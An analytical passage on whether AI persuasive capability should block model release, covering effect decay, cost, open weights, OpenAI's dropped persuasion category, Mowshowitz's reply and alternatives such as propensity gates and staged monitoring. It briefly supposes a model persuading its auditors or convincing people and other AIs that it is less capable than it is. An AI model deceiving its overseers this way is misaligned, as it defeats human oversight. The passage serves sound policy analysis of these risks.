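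Most of the AI's lead over the human persuaders disappears with time. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the gap had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The expert comparison is therefore a stronger reason to hold back a release over harms that happen quickly, such as fraud or a campaign on the eve of an election, than over slow changes in public opinion. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study didn't test that.

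The AI's lead seems to come largely from how much it can write. When it was limited to human speed and message length, the lead disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Instead of withholding the model, a developer could limit long, rapid replies in conversations that try to change someone's politics. People who wanted a thorough explanation would lose out, and anyone running an open model could remove the limit.

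The low cost of AI persuasion is another argument for making release depend on how persuasive a model is. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages, while the computing for a chatbot conversation costs a few pence. This saving matters much more to a company whose assistant already has millions of users, or to a fraudster with a stolen list of phone numbers, than to a campaign that first has to spend several dollars on advertising to find each willing listener.

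The strongest argument for holding back a release concerns open weights. A developer can later release a model it withheld by mistake, but it cannot recall published weights or monitor how people use them. This argument applies only to open release, and it weakens if similar weights are already public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing open models, calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule. Two equally capable models can warrant different decisions, for example if people can easily find a substitute for only one of them.

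Persuasion can also contribute to other dangers. A model that is breaking into a company's network may need to talk an employee into revealing a password. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with harmful objectives could influence the people who audit it. In such cases the model might need to persuade only one person, so the low take-up of political chatbots is not reassuring. But an average effect on policy opinions is a poor guide to whether a model could deceive an auditor or an employee. These dangers are therefore a better reason to add social engineering tests to existing gates for cybersecurity and loss of control than to create a separate gate based on opinion points.

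### The case against a gate

A release check limited to the most capable models may miss the most persuasive ones, because people can train small open models to persuade. The best evidence for this is the small Llama model that matched an older GPT-4o in persuasiveness, although it needed a reward model trained on conversations whose persuasive effect had been measured. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most transcripts from the expert study, partly because people could use them, together with the outcomes, to train persuasion models. Such data may be worth controlling even if the small models are not. Controlling it would offer limited protection, since any company with enough users can collect its own data on what makes them buy, donate or stay.

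Another objection is that harm depends on how people use a model and how many people they reach. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this case for content in general. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that fears about AI and persuasion are likely to prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

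The population estimates support the argument against holding back a release over campaign chatbots, where low take-up reduces an 8-point effect to about a tenth of a point. The argument is less convincing for assistants that people already consult every day, because these can affect political views even when the user isn't looking for political news. The difficulty of changing public opinion also doesn't protect individuals from fraud.

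Few academic researchers seem to have argued specifically for or against a release gate. Those who are more worried tend to recommend further safeguards and testing, which are compatible with a gate but don't require one. Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether accuracy safeguards can keep pace with persuasive capability to be among the most important questions their results raise. Chang and colleagues suggest that companies and policymakers consider rules on disclosing post-training and testing for unprompted persuasion.

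Persuasion also does good. A model might convince someone to keep taking their blood pressure tablets, and in earlier experiments, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with lasting effect. A release rule based only on persuasiveness would rate the model best at correcting false beliefs as the most dangerous. Tappin's standard compares a conversation with what would have happened without it. By that standard, even a one-sided conversation could leave someone better informed if it replaced misleading campaign material.

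Whether persuasive capability should hold back a release depends on the accuracy of the model's claims, which users are badly placed to judge. In the expert study, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

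Losing a persuasive model's benefits is a strong objection to withholding the model, but a weaker one to requiring safeguards. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its ability to promote conspiracy theories much more than its ability to correct them, so a developer could respond to a high persuasion score by requiring accuracy and keep most of the benefit.

People also disagree about which influence is harmful, just as raters disagreed about whether borderline replies were manipulative. An efficacy test avoids this dispute by counting every change of opinion, but the developer then has to decide which changes are acceptable. People agree more easily about narrow harms, such as persuading someone to join a terrorist group or give their savings to a fraudster, than about political influence in general.

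Holding back a persuasive model gives power to whoever makes that decision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among the wealthy organisations best able to use it, or among the developers who decide which positions their models will argue for. Restricting release could make both problems worse. If a developer let only approved customers use its most persuasive model, large corporations would probably find approval easier to get than small charities and local activists, who might have gained most from cheap advocacy. Blocking only clearly harmful uses would concentrate influence less than restricting persuasive uses in general.

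### OpenAI's argument and Mowshowitz's reply

OpenAI has a point that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions across society, since no single company can stop a campaign from switching to a rival's model or an open one. It is less clear that the remedies OpenAI names would help. Standards and laws for showing where content came from can expose a forged recording, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A law requiring chatbots to declare their intention to persuade might do more about persuasive conversations, since such a declaration roughly halved a chatbot's effect in another experiment.

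In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has a part to play and that OpenAI can deal with medium-level persuasion elsewhere. But he rejects the argument as applied to the two higher levels in OpenAI's 2023 framework. He argues that if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, society could not cope, even with advance warning. He also thinks a developer should track a danger long before it arrives, which was the purpose of the framework.

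The only technical reason he can find for the exclusion is OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He agrees that it makes sense to leave out harms people can fix later, but doubts that persuasion is one of them. People who have fallen under a model's influence might not want to stop it. A model at the critical level could presumably persuade its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it had not reached that level.

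Current models are nowhere near this in the experiments. They move the average person by 13 or 14 points on a policy question, most of the effect is gone within months, and the participants were not giving up anything important to them. If people recover once they stop talking to a model, they can also correct the mistake. But participants had only one conversation, or a few on different issues, so the experiments don't show whether people would recover from the influence of a model they consulted every day. The evidence that people rarely notice false claims gives some support to Mowshowitz's concern. Even if people do recover, an election result or a bank transfer can be hard to undo.

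OpenAI has a better reason for excluding persuasion than Mowshowitz allows. Its framework also requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and opinion experiments don't yet do that. However, OpenAI has research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but that no one can yet measure rigorously. Mowshowitz objects that persuasion isn't even in one of those categories, and the measurement problem strengthens his objection. Putting it there would have committed OpenAI to developing better tests and sharing its findings where feasible, without blocking any release.

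OpenAI's decision to drop the persuasion category also shows a weakness of voluntary release limits. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) notes that the company's recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion, one level below the limit. There is no evidence that this prompted the change. Even so, a company that can remove a limit when its models are that close to it offers the public little assurance.

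### Alternatives to a single gate

Several narrower measures could replace or supplement a gate on persuasive capability. The table compares how well they address the three routes to harm: misuse by outsiders, a company steering its own users, and unintended influence.

| Measure | Misuse by outsiders | Companies steering users | Unintended influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on persuasion training and access to fine-tuning | Partly, but not prompting | Partly, but not prompting | Partly, if it covers the developer's own training |
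| Gate on propensity | Little, if they can remove safeguards | Yes, for tactics the test recognises | Yes, for tactics the test recognises |
| Limits on political or commercial use | Only where the developer can enforce them | Yes, if someone checks | No |
| Staged release with monitoring | Only on the developer's own service | Partly | Yes, if the developer measures changes in users |
| Published results without a threshold | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |

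**Persuasion training and fine-tuning.** A developer could require a special review before it trains a model on persuasion outcomes or lets customers do so, since such training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The review would also address the unintended effect that Chang and colleagues found after further training on harmless arguments. That effect seems to depend on training, because when they instead adjusted the model's internal activity directly, attempts to persuade rose only slightly in some categories and fell in most others.

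Current rules are weaker than this. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, deciding to allow fine-tuning or publish a model's weights can require a new assessment. But a model fine-tuned from one below the high capability level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Fortune reports that he was criticising the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models.

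It would also be hard to define what the review should cover. A shop that trains its assistant on which conversations led to a sale is training it to persuade, even though the shop may describe this as customer service. A customer who can't fine-tune a commercial model can still tell it to supply facts and evidence, which increased such models' persuasiveness more than the reward model did.

**Propensity.** A developer could refuse to release a model that too often uses manipulative tactics or argues for clearly harmful acts. It can test for this in minutes, without deciding how much influence is too much. A 10 per cent limit on how often a model attempts to argue for harmful acts would have blocked the release of Gemini 3 Pro at both the lower and higher levels of reasoning tested. To cover companies that use a model to steer their users, the tests would need to include realistic sales and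 campaign instructions as well as ordinary conversations.

This gate does little against an outsider who removes a model's safeguards, because a well-behaved model may still be highly persuasive without them. It would also miss a model that misleads people with selected true facts or subtly favours one party in its summaries. Gemini was almost as persuasive without instructions to manipulate, so a lower propensity to manipulate might reduce the harm to people's reasoning without much reducing how often they change their minds.

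**Limits on use.** OpenAI restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and a developer or legislature could also forbid assistants to sell certain products to vulnerable people. Such rules apply directly to the company that writes the system prompt, which a capability test before release can't examine. They let a model encourage someone to see a doctor but forbid it to run a hidden campaign. They don't address unintended influence, and a developer can't enforce them on people who run open weights themselves. A broad ban on political use would also stop small campaigns that might benefit from cheap advocacy.

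The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, describes releasing a model in stages so that the developer can learn from real use before full release. A developer can also prevent misuse more easily when it offers access through an API than when it publishes the weights. Both practices fit OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release.

Monitoring is good at finding a network of accounts that runs an influence campaign, but much worse at finding a small political slant, because each conversation may look innocent. A staged release could help detect a slant if the developer chose the first users at random from people who had consented to a study, and surveyed both them and the participants still waiting for access. With about 14,000 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a shift of half a point. Without such a survey, the developer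 may learn only whether people like the new model, as OpenAI did before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

A developer could publish persuasion results with every major release without setting a threshold. This wouldn't directly prevent harm, and a high score might even attract customers who want a persuasive model. But the developer wouldn't have to claim to know how many points are dangerous, and outsiders could notice if it had approved five one-point rises one at a time. To make such rises visible, the developer would have to report the standard error, the most persuasive instructions it tried, the accuracy of the model's claims, and a comparison with the same fixed baseline each time. A regulator could require these reports so that a company couldn't stop publishing them when the results became inconvenient.
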